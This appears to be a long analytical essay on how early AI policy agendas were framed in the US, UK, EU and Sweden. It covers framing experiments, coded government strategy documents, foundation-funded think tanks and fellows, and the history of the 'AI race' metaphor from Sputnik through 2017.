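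One finding resembles the Polya urn, in which each draw makes another of the same colour more likely. What people read in the third session depended heavily on what they had read in the second. After adjustment for that, the opinion people formed in the first session no longer predicted their choices. Reading habits seemed to sustain themselves. Some of this must reflect stable tastes, though, and a correlation between one week's reading and the next can't separate taste from habit.

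The frames also affected opinions on subjects that nobody had mentioned. The inequality frame made people more favourable to immigration and to higher taxes for government services, and the costs frame made them less favourable to both. These effects reversed or persisted in much the same pattern as the effects on opinions about health care. The frames did not affect opinions on same-sex marriage, education, the environment or defence. A frame that people learn in one debate can therefore influence their opinions in another that involves similar considerations. Someone who has spent years hearing about trade rivalry with China may have a half-formed view of AI competition before hearing anything about AI.

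### Who should be most affected

Health care was an unusually prominent issue. In national polls at the time, an average of 9.6 percent of Americans named it the country's most important problem, near the top of the list. Druckman and colleagues expected different results on an issue that mattered less to people, because people would not bother to read up on it.

Studies of election campaigns fit this idea reasonably well. Gerber and colleagues tested television advertisements at the start of a year-long race for governor of Texas. The advertisements swayed voters immediately, but the effect soon disappeared. Hill and colleagues found that the effects of presidential advertisements also decayed quickly, except among the best-informed voters.

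Druckman and colleagues also ran a small study during a 2010 congressional race in Illinois. They showed 48 voters a copy of one candidate's website in May and contacted them again in October. Voters who had meanwhile looked for more information about that candidate had shifted by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.5 points for those who hadn't looked. But the voters chose whether to look, and those who did may have had firmer views to begin with.

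This suggests that early frames for AI affected the public and specialists differently. In the late 2010s, AI policy was a minor issue for most voters, who had little reason to seek out more after hearing one speech about it, so early frames should have faded for them. But officials drafting AI strategies, think tank analysts and technology reporters read about AI every working day, which made them much more like the participants who were given 35 articles. If early frames had a lasting psychological effect, it was probably strongest among the few hundred people who went on to write the documents that everybody else read. This is an inference from research on health care and elections, and specialists may also be better than students at noticing when a frame is wrong.

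Chong and Druckman returned to the problem in a 2013 study of counter-frames, the rival descriptions people offer in reply to an established frame. They found that a counter-frame's success depends on how strongly people already hold their opinion. Hearing an early frame several times can give strong opinions even to people who don't usually form them quickly. So how long a first mover goes unanswered, and how often it repeats its frame in that time, may matter more than when it began.

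### People who have already heard the message

Researchers running these experiments on AI today also face a problem political scientists call pretreatment, in which participants may have absorbed the frame before they arrive. This distorts an experiment only if participants had already come across a similar message and paid attention to it, it changed their opinion, and the change lasted until the experiment.

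The more successful a frame has been in politics, the less effect it may show in an experiment. Suppose a researcher shows a thousand Americans a paragraph about the need to beat China at AI, and their support for regulation does not change. It could be that the race frame doesn't influence opinion, or that everyone it could persuade was persuaded years ago. The experiment alone can't show which is true.

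Researchers can get around this by asking people beforehand how much they have heard about the subject, or by running the same test in a country where politicians rarely use the frame. They can also test a counter-frame. If opinions change a lot when someone argues that there is no race, the earlier frame was probably sustaining those opinions, though not very strongly.

Pretreatment doesn't always make a familiar message ineffective, as the health care experiment shows. Druckman and colleagues found the costs frame in 73 percent of 387 *New York Times* articles on health care reform and the inequality frame in just 6 percent. The more familiar costs frame still had the larger effect. Averaged across the three groups that began with it, it lowered support by about 1.2 points relative to people who read nothing about health care, while the inequality frame raised support by about 0.6. One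 explanation is that the sample already leaned towards government insurance, since 68 percent of the non-student participants were Democrats, and so had more room to move down the scale than up.

The same figures show a limit of the whole literature. The "first" frame in these experiments is only the first one in the study, and it reaches people who have already lived through years of argument. Nobody in Illinois in late 2010, for example, was hearing about the cost of health care for the first time. The claim about AI concerns a rarer case, the first frame that anyone attached to a new problem. A primacy effect might be stronger there, because people have no earlier opinion to weaken it. It might also be weaker, since people with no opinion on a subject seldom care enough to read further.

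### Tests with messages about AI

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on tests with 8,255 people in the United States. The institute, a non-profit that advises advocates on how to talk about social problems, wanted to find descriptions of AI that would make people notice biased data, see harm to poor and minority communities as systematic, and support regulation. It published the results in May 2026, but the three main surveys, with 7,867 participants, ran between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants therefore answered before ChatGPT was released, and none had seen the AI released in the past three years.

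Each participant in the surveys read one of 32 short messages, or no message, and then immediately answered questions. The effects were modest. A message describing AI as "echoing" society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 percent compared with no message, a difference that was not statistically significant. A version that also mentioned the interests of powerful people raised agreement by 6.5 percent. Describing AI as "amplifying" bias reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent.

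These results have several weaknesses as evidence about framing. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, a few differences would look significant by chance. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading any paragraph about AI. Many messages also came close to supplying the answer. Someone who has just read that biased AI can "cause real harm" and then agrees that biased AI causes harm may only be repeating the message. Support for policies would have been a better test. The surveys did ask about it, but the graphs published in support of the recommendations cover only beliefs about AI.

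Interviews and focus groups suggest that people's existing frame can change easily. According to FrameWorks Institute, many Americans think of AI as opposed to humans, and some participants said it might one day take over. Researchers then showed those participants a definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and lacks human awareness. They seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as a tool that people control. Examples of biased policing, child welfare and health insurance systems also shifted focus groups' attention from existential threat to preventing harm.

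A couple of sentences shifted people away from a picture of AI they had probably held for years. This looks like a large recency effect, but the researchers measured it within a single session. The health care experiment suggests that what people read over the next three weeks would determine whether it lasted, and FrameWorks did not follow up.

The new definition is also a frame in its own right. It makes the human designer responsible and turns fear of the machine into a misunderstanding. FrameWorks Institute treats the idea that AI poses an existential threat as a misconception to correct, but the argument for that threat does not require AI to be conscious. A system could pursue a harmful goal competently without being aware of anything. The participants were reassured on a point that many of the people who worry about extinction would happily concede. (Other experimenters have tested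 a neighbouring question, whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms.)

None of the 32 messages described AI as a race between countries. Adapting the health care design would be a good way to test that frame. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read first either that America must beat China or that AI needs safety rules. Participants would then read whatever they liked for a few weeks before seeing the other message. At the end, researchers would measure support for a specific law to see which frame had lasted. They would also need a third group to read both messages on the first day, so they could tell how much of any advantage came from the delay.

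The audience for a frame includes legislators, who can put it into law. In an experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and compared messages built around a narrative with messages built around expert information. The narratives engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did, which is notable for such a technical subject. It means that an advocate with a good story and no data could compete for legislators' attention in the years when few states had AI laws. But clicking on an email is an early step that takes little effort. The experiment is evidence about getting onto the agenda, and a legislator who engaged with a story might still vote against the policy it supported in a later session.

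### From minds to institutions

The health care debate shows that findings about how a frame affects readers may not apply to governments. In the laboratory, people rated the inequality frame about as effective as the costs frame, and it raised support for government insurance. Yet it was nearly absent from the *New York Times* during the fight over reform, and Obama's allies seldom used it. Druckman and colleagues think this was because Obama needed the support of moderates, conservatives and industries with money at stake, who could block the law and most of whom rejected arguments about inequality. The administration chose its words for the people who could stop the bill, so a frame's effect on ordinary readers had little influence on how much it was used.

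A defence ministry's China office can keep using the race frame after its analysts have stopped believing it. Staff also leave, and after ten years most people in the office may never have heard the speech that led to its creation. A primacy effect in their predecessors' minds can't explain what these newer staff write.

Experiments on individuals are most useful for understanding how the two levels influence each other. Repetition sustained the first frame's effect in the health care study, but the researchers had to write four new articles a week for each participant who needed them. In politics, yearly rankings and committee hearings on competition with China can provide that repetition. A new official with no opinion about AI may then hear the race frame several times before anyone offers a different one.

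## Who set the early AI policy agenda, and how did they describe the problem?

At the end of 2020, the US government's AI documents contained much more about economic growth than about China. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had listed on AI.gov as key AI strategies. Most came from the White House and executive agencies.

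Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs, recording the problems and solutions each one mentioned, the events and statistics it cited, and which of three frames it used. A paragraph could use more than one frame. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth, productivity and skilled jobs. The ethics frame covers social harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and the geopolitics frame covers military and economic rivalry between states.

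| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents that mention it most |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

In the other seven documents, no frame came out ahead.

Nearly all the documents mentioned ethics, but mostly in introductions and mission statements, and their proposals were about other things. Four kinds of solution made up 53 percent of those Schiff recorded: cooperation (mainly between government and industry), research and wider use of AI, access to data, and worker training. The problem mentioned most often was that the country might miss out on AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up about 16 percent of the problems mentioned.

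Ethical concerns often appeared as obstacles to adoption. In 2020, for example, the Commerce Department warned that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". In Entman's terms, the problem is public suspicion and the remedy is reassurance, whether or not the system is actually biased.

The documents also drew on a narrow range of evidence. Nearly 96 percent of their 274 references to events that had drawn attention to AI were to what Schiff calls traditional events, such as technical breakthroughs or military developments. They hardly mentioned news stories about wrongful arrests or self-driving car crashes. The exact figure depends on the categories, though, because Schiff counted five kinds of event as traditional and only two (protests, and scandals or disasters) as anything else. Expert warnings were among the five, so Stephen Hawking's warnings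 about AI would apparently have counted as traditional.

Statistics had a similar slant, at 84 percent. Schiff connects this to the published indices of the time, most of which measured countries' data infrastructure, research output and skilled workers. This gives some support to the idea that regular rankings help keep a frame in place, but Schiff didn't test whether the indices came before the officials' interest in those subjects, and the interest may have come first.

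Schiff was the only coder, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have labelled the paragraphs the same way. Innovation and geopolitics are especially hard to tell apart, and Trump's 2019 order on maintaining American leadership in AI could count as either. The documents also leave out Congress, where the debate may have sounded different. Still, the gap between 40 documents and four is large, so an early lead in the government's own strategies probably can't explain the race frame's later success.

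### An older way of talking about technology

Some military and security bodies were among the most cautious. The Air Force wrote in 2019 that "artificial intelligence is not the solution to every problem". Schiff suggests that agencies interpreted ethics through the jobs they already had. The road safety agency knew how to handle the safety of automated cars, and the armed forces knew how to think about civilian casualties, but neither had any means of reducing inequality. If that's right, the way the US government was already organised did a lot to shape the early agenda.

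Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found a similar mixture of aims for AI in documents from the EU and the United States. The study covers 49 documents published between 2016 and 2018 by organisations including governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks. Ulnicane looked for two frames in them, one in which the purpose of AI is economic growth and national competitiveness, and another in which it is to help with large social problems such as disease, poverty and climate change.

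Early policy documents commonly presented AI as a source of economic growth and as a solution to social problems, often both in the same document. A 2016 White House report cited a forecast that AI could double annual growth in the countries studied by 2035. A British parliamentary group expected AI to add £140 billion to the economy by 2034. The European Commission said AI was already helping to treat chronic diseases and fight climate change, but said little about how uncertain or political such problems are. Britain's industrial strategy named AI as one of four "Grand challenges", alongside the ageing of society.

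Ulnicane had planned to study the controversy between two frames, growth and social benefits, but found none. The documents promised both and didn't address what a government should do if it had to choose between them. Ulnicane didn't count how often each frame appeared, so the study can't show which carried more weight. Ulnicane also looked for only these two frames, so a document mainly about dangerous uses of AI would have been hard to classify.

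The competitiveness frame is decades older than AI policy. Ulnicane traces it to the beginnings of technology policy in the 1950s and 1960s. The United States invested heavily in technology out of fear of the Soviet Union in the late 1950s and of Japan in the 1980s. European officials worried about falling behind America, then Japan, and more recently China. The European Commission's 2018 statement that European industry "cannot miss the train" would also have fit debates about microchips 30 years earlier.

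Claims about first movers are harder to support if officials already described every new technology as a contest that their country might lose. In that case, whoever first said it about AI added little, and the choice of framing that mattered may have been made in the 1950s.

An inherited frame can still lead to different policies. British documents and the Commission both described AI as a global competition between countries. The British documents tended to treat regulation as a burden that might make companies less competitive, while the Commission presented Europe's ethical and legal rules as an advantage.

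### Did the public lead Congress?

Officials' documents don't show where their ideas came from. To look for an answer, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined the timing of what different groups said between 2017 and 2019. The study found a link between public and congressional attention only when the public discussed AI's economic side.

Schiff collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. A text counted as using a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's list. A long article almost always contains such a word, which helps explain why 90 percent of the articles counted as using the innovation frame, compared with 19 percent of the public's tweets. Changes within one group over time are more informative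 than comparisons between groups. In Congress, the share of AI tweets using the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half, and the share using the competition frame (Schiff's term for rivalry with China) grew from almost nothing to about a quarter.

To find out who led, Schiff used vector autoregression, which has separate forecasting equations for Congress, the public and the newspaper. Each equation predicts one group's tweets this week from the numbers that each group produced in the previous two weeks.

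Suppose members of Congress have posted about seven tweets a week for months, and the public's posts suddenly jump from 31,000 to 45,000. An equation that uses only Congress's past tweets predicts another seven next week, while one that also uses the public's posts predicts eight. If the second equation is usually more accurate, the public's posts help predict Congress's. The researcher can then add an artificial jump to one group's numbers and use the equations to estimate how the other groups' numbers would change over the following weeks.

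A jump in public attention to AI led members of Congress to tweet more about it, but Congress's attention had no noticeable effect on the public's. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, which is notable for a technical subject, though most of the variation came from other factors.

Schiff also ran a simpler model that compares two groups at a time. It estimates how Congress's weekly tweets change when the public's posts rise by one standard deviation, a typical weekly fluctuation.

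| Subject of the public's and Congress's tweets | Change in Congress's tweets | Probability of a result this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

These percentages describe small numbers of tweets. The 22.4 percent increase is about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress, since Schiff gives the average as 6.66 a week. (Dividing 1,477 tweets by three years gives more than nine a week, which would make the increase about 16 percent.) The simpler model also compares attention within the same week, so it can't show who moved first. Only the forecasting equations test that, and they gave the same pattern, in which the public influenced tweets about AI in general and about innovation, but Schiff detected no influence on tweets about ethics or competition.

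Schiff found evidence of public influence on economic subjects but not on ethics, though this doesn't rule out an influence on ethics. The estimate for ethics was 13.1 percent, not much smaller than the estimate for innovation, and with only two or three ethics tweets a week from Congress, Schiff could easily have missed a real effect.

Even the forecasting equations show only that one thing came before another, and Schiff wrote that such methods may only "nod towards causation". If a company releases an impressive new model, enthusiasts might post about it within hours, while a senator's office takes until the following week to approve a statement. The public's posts would then help to predict the senator's, even if the senator would have said the same thing without them. Similarly, if a committee schedules a hearing, advocates might tweet about it the week before and members on the day,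 so the hearing would cause tweets that precede it. Including the newspaper in the equations helps a little, because big events usually make the news.

The public in Schiff's study consists of people who added #AI to their posts, and they are more likely than most people to be excited about the technology or to work with it. Schiff thinks this probably explains why so many of the posts were about innovation. Some of what looks like public influence on Congress may be influence from the technology sector.

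Members of Congress used the competition frame more and more over the three years, but their use of it had almost no connection with the public's. This is the clearest hint that Congress wasn't getting its ideas from the public. Schiff suggests that members turned instead to experts on military affairs and foreign policy.

### Other countries and other speakers

In Sweden, academics wrote more of the early newspaper opinion articles about AI than any other group. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading newspapers for opinion articles from 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, but only 74 were about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and campaigners or other non-governmental organisations 10. The remaining four had authors from both companies and universities.

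Three researchers divided the articles between them and recorded whether the main argument concerned a long-term risk such as human extinction, a short-term risk such as biased policing, or no risk at all. They put 11 articles in the first group, 31 in the second and 32 in the third. Politicians never wrote about long-term risk, and most of their articles didn't raise any risk. (The published table isn't quite reliable on this, because its entries for politicians add up to 12 articles and its total says 14.)

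Very few people in this sample wrote about long-term risk, and none of the computer scientists did. Academics working alone wrote eight of the 11 articles on it. One professor, a mathematician, wrote four, which shows how much one early speaker can matter in a small country's press. It's less clear that this mattered to policy. Sweden's main AI rules came from the EU, and opinion pages attract academics, while ministers and companies have other ways to be heard.

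Bruinsma and colleagues have some stake in the subject. A Wallenberg research programme on AI partly funded them, and one of them had co-written two of the articles they studied, including one headlined with the claim that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. Other members of the team coded those two articles.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, compared the metaphors speakers used in a 300,000-word sample from the EU, Britain and the United States, much of it from committee hearings, and sorted them into 22 types. Company representatives repeatedly described AI as a race towards a prize. Civil servants described a journey, with steps, paths and milestones. Advocates and academics used war metaphors and many others, without settling on one.

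Stone thinks this consistency helps companies. A legislator hears a civil servant and then a company describe progress as movement along a road, but only the company says where the road goes. Stone's argument is about discipline and repetition, and doesn't depend on who spoke first.

Stone's race is often different from the contest with China. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that companies were racing to be first and that testing should happen "at regular checkpoints". He was using a racing metaphor to ask for oversight, but a study that counted the word "race" would group his statement with demands to beat Beijing.

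Stone also argues that advocates who use war metaphors accidentally push the public towards the companies' view. In Stone's account, a war needs an enemy, and most people distrust technology executives but don't think they are wicked enough to justify a war. They settle on a foreign state instead, and then a national champion in the race sounds like a good idea. There is little evidence for this theory. Stone gives no figures for how often each group used each metaphor, and reports no test of what listeners concluded. The page that presents the findings also advertises Stone's help with messaging, which gives Stone a reason to believe that advocates' messages are failing.

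Journalists may have aired many interpretations of AI, while companies repeated the ones that helped them sell products and find partners. Governments may have written a still narrower set into policy, since a law has room for fewer ideas than a newspaper does. It seems less likely that the ideas passed from journalists to companies to governments in that order. The White House's first AI reports, published in 2016, already used the economic frame, which the White House took from older technology policy. In Schiff's simpler model, newspaper attention was associated with 13 percent more tweets from Congress, and attention from Congress was associated with 8.5 percent more newspaper articles, so each probably reacted to the other.

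### Think tanks with staff and drafts ready

Officials writing an order or a bill need more specific proposals than a speech or a newspaper article provides. In Kingdon's model, people with a proposal ready have the advantage when a policy window opens. One American foundation had been funding such people for about three years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Open Philanthropy is a foundation that gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Between 2019 and 2021, it gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That was nearly all of CSET's funding.

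CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips, the first of which came out in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites *WIRED* reporting that traced the key work on the rules to a few people with links to both CSET and the White House science office. Matheny had also worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in its 2021 report.

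Open Philanthropy also supplied junior staff. It invited people with or without policy experience to apply for training and be matched with federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. The first 15 fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity, started in the summer of 2022, and Open Philanthropy paid almost $3 million towards their class. The programme became the Horizon Fellowship. Its founder told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that organisations like Horizon do mainly "cultural" work, because AI engineers and government hiring managers come from different worlds.

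After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, a much older think tank that does a lot of work for the US government. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Part of it went to training in technology policy and part to a new research centre on China. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million for training and research. It also gave $6 million to RAND's centre for technology and security policy.

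The new China centre could help sustain the framing of AI as a race, or it could weaken it, since researchers who know China well may be the most likely to find faults in that framing. The grant record doesn't show what the centre's researchers concluded.

These organisations had an advantage because they were ready when the government began to hire people and write rules about the most advanced models. None of them was the first to describe AI as a policy problem. The White House had published its reports three years before CSET received its funding. Their advantage fits the gambler's model of lock-in, in which being ahead at the decisive time matters more than being first.

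### The charge of undue influence

Bordelon's (2023) Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made this arrangement controversial. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the network wanted policymakers to "put AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda", and that this might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

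The foundation had given $30 million to OpenAI, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021. Critics with very different politics could agree that a licensing system would suit a small group of large companies and keep competitors out. The AI researcher Deborah Raji made this argument in comments published by Politico, and The New American, the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, quoted them.

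In 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar charge about RAND in a letter to Matheny. RAND had acknowledged helping the White House with Biden's 2023 order on AI. Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied substantial drafts, especially for the section that makes developers of powerful models report safety tests. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed it.

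The six matches are weaker evidence than they seem. The White House had presumably been working on the order for months by September, so the testimony may have reflected existing drafts. The testimony and the order may also both have borrowed from proposals circulating in Washington. RAND's own admission and the reported drafts are better evidence. They show that RAND helped write the order, but not whether the White House would have asked for something similar anyway. The letter is also partisan, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of using AI policy to censor Americans.

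The replies vary in strength. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a RAND spokesperson said that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results, which doesn't address the complaint about who pays for the research. Open Philanthropy said it was separate from Horizon and denied having a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. But it had created the programme and run its first year, so the separation was quite new.

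Horizon says that it doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI.) That spread is some evidence against partisan bias, but it reveals little about bias towards a particular view of AI, because people who worry about extinction can work for either party. Fifteen fellows is a small number in a Congress of 535 members, but where they worked mattered more. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that staff with Open Philanthropy funding worked in all three offices that the Senate majority leader had chosen to lead on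 AI. One critic in that article called the money for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Documents the newspaper obtained support him on one point, showing that Georgetown kept paying his salary but the federal government reimbursed it every month while he worked on the chip rules. The Examiner also acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. In that case the money didn't change anyone's mind, but it did put more people with one set of views in positions close to government.

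Much of the coverage comes from Bordelon's Politico articles on the fellows and on RAND, which *The New American*, DailyAI and Cruz's letter all relied on. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the first article in *Fortune* four days later, said Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although it had published its first fellows' names on its website the year before. The "billionaire-backed network" had become a frame of its own, and each retelling gave later writers another source to cite.

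Transformer has the opposite problem, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer discloses this, and the article still names the foundation among those that shaped Biden's policy towards China, so the funding evidently didn't prevent criticism. It could still have affected the article's emphasis, which is mostly on companies and investors.

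Better evidence would come from comparing similar congressional offices with and without a fellow to see whether their bills and hearings changed after the fellow arrived. There should be enough cases by now. TechCongress (2026), a separate fellowship, sent 16 people to Capitol Hill in January 2026, and Horizon advertised through Rutgers that year for fellows to start by August 2027. Offices that ask for a fellow probably care more about AI already, so for a fair comparison, the offices without one would need to have asked for a fellow and not gotten one.

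Critics also disagree about what this network was promoting. Bordelon's article is about extinction, while Transformer's is about the race with China. Both could be right, because some people in the network believed that whoever built AGI first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. For them, keeping advanced chips from China was part of making AI safe. The government restricted the chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, but didn't order companies to report their safety tests until a year later.

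## How did AI development come to be described as a race?

By the time the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019, American politicians had been describing new technology as a race against a foreign rival for more than 60 years. They described rockets this way after 1957 and computers in the early 1980s. Both scares led to spending on AI research, and later speakers could compare the situation to them when China announced its own plans for AI.

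### Sputnik and the Fifth Generation

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite did little more than send out a radio signal, but a rocket that could put it into orbit might also carry a warhead to the United States. Within a year, the US government had created NASA and the military research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, and had begun paying for more teaching in science and foreign languages. Some of the alarm was mistaken. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States turned out to have more long-range missiles.

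Americans mostly remember the space race as a success, in which the country took fright at Sputnik, spent heavily and reached the Moon first. A politician who calls something a "Sputnik moment" is recommending the same response. But the comparison could also support an international agreement. According to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*, the contest eventually helped bring about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which declared space the "province of all mankind".

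In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The next year, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a popular book warning that Japan could take over the computer industry and calling for a national American effort. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold AI programs and would probably have gained business from such an effort.

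DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It aimed to build a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA's staff had already been planning a large computing programme, and Japan gave them an argument that persuaded Congress. In Kingdon's terms, the staff had a solution ready and attached it to a problem that had just caught people's attention.

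The Japanese project ended without producing the machines that Americans had feared. They had some reason for the fear, since Japanese firms did overtake American ones in memory chips during the 1980s. American officials still kept describing AI development as a race, and later changed the rival. The government had set up ARPA because of one race, and 25 years later the same agency had staff and plans ready for another. The agency's continuity is better evidence of path dependence than a shared metaphor, because it shows which organisation carried the idea forward.

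### The safety researchers' arms race

Researchers worried about dangerous AI were writing about an "AI arms race" more than three years before any country had a national AI strategy. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. The three researchers worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival.

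In the model, each team has a randomly assigned ability and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's caution is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity towards its rivals, from 0, where it doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

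A team that becomes slightly less careful is slightly more likely to win, but if it was going to win anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. Adding teams weakens this reason for caution, because each team is less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of caution. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from weakest possible to strongest possible.

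| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely in every column. Adding teams does too, except that it can make the race safer when information is private and ability plays a larger role. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams have no information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a later model, gives a more mixed result. Rivals may cut corners if they learn that they are close, but may compete less hard if they learn that they are far apart.

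Armstrong and colleagues treated racing itself as the problem, and recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In the Sputnik version, the same metaphor supports nearly the opposite advice, because the problem is the rival's lead and the remedy is to go faster.

The model also gives a reason to worry about how people talk, although its creators didn't draw this conclusion. Enmity depends partly on what each side believes about the other, so a speech that makes a rival's victory sound unbearable would raise the risk of disaster even if it changed nothing else.

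Avoiding a race became a regular concern in this community. In January 2017, researchers at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, adopted "race avoidance" as one of 23 principles for AI. The philosopher Patrick Lin told the institute that competition was good but an arms race was bad, and that cooperation would have to start with the culture of research. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the company GoodAI, wrote up a workshop on the pitfalls of a race, such as neglected safety procedures and benefits that most people would never share.

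There is little sign that governments took the idea of an AI race from AI safety researchers. The Pentagon had its own reasons to think about rivals, and in 2014 it announced a strategy for keeping its technological lead over Russia and China. The safety researchers were the first to model an AI race and warn about it, but the idea of a military technology race was older and already had an audience with money to spend.

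### The summer of 2017

China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then its core AI industry was supposed to be worth a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

The Chinese plan also used a version of the race frame, describing AI as a new focus of international competition. It was partly a reaction to the United States. The White House had published its first AI reports nine months earlier, and AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's success China's Sputnik moment. American commentators then responded to China's reaction.

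On 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share what it knew, but his first remark spread much more widely. Three days later, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

*Wired* ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" on 8 August, before Putin spoke. *The Wall Street Journal* followed with "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018, and in November of that year Bloomberg announced that China was winning.

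The facts explain part of this. China had set out to lead the world in AI, and a journalist could have called that a competition without thinking of Sputnik. But "race" also implies a finish line that only one country can reach first, which China's plan didn't establish. The Stimson Center asks whether AI has a finish line or whether progress is more of a continuum. Coming second would still be worth a lot if that country could use most of what the winner invented.

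In April 2018, Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military, made a fuller case against the phrase in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*. She pointed out that AI is a collection of techniques and that many of their military uses, such as maintenance and logistics, aren't weapons. American and Chinese researchers also worked together, often to the benefit of both. Kania suggested that the great powers could share ways to make military AI safer, as the United States had done during the Cold War with its technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

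But Kania rejected the word "arms" more firmly than the word "race". She thought that military competition was real, called AI a strategic technology and noted that China had a plan while the United States didn't. A reader who agreed with the whole article could still conclude that America needed to catch up.

### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

The best-known criticism of the race frame appeared within months of China's plan. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, finished a draft of *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017 and shared a best-paper award for it at an AI ethics conference the following February. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussing the 2013 race model with them.

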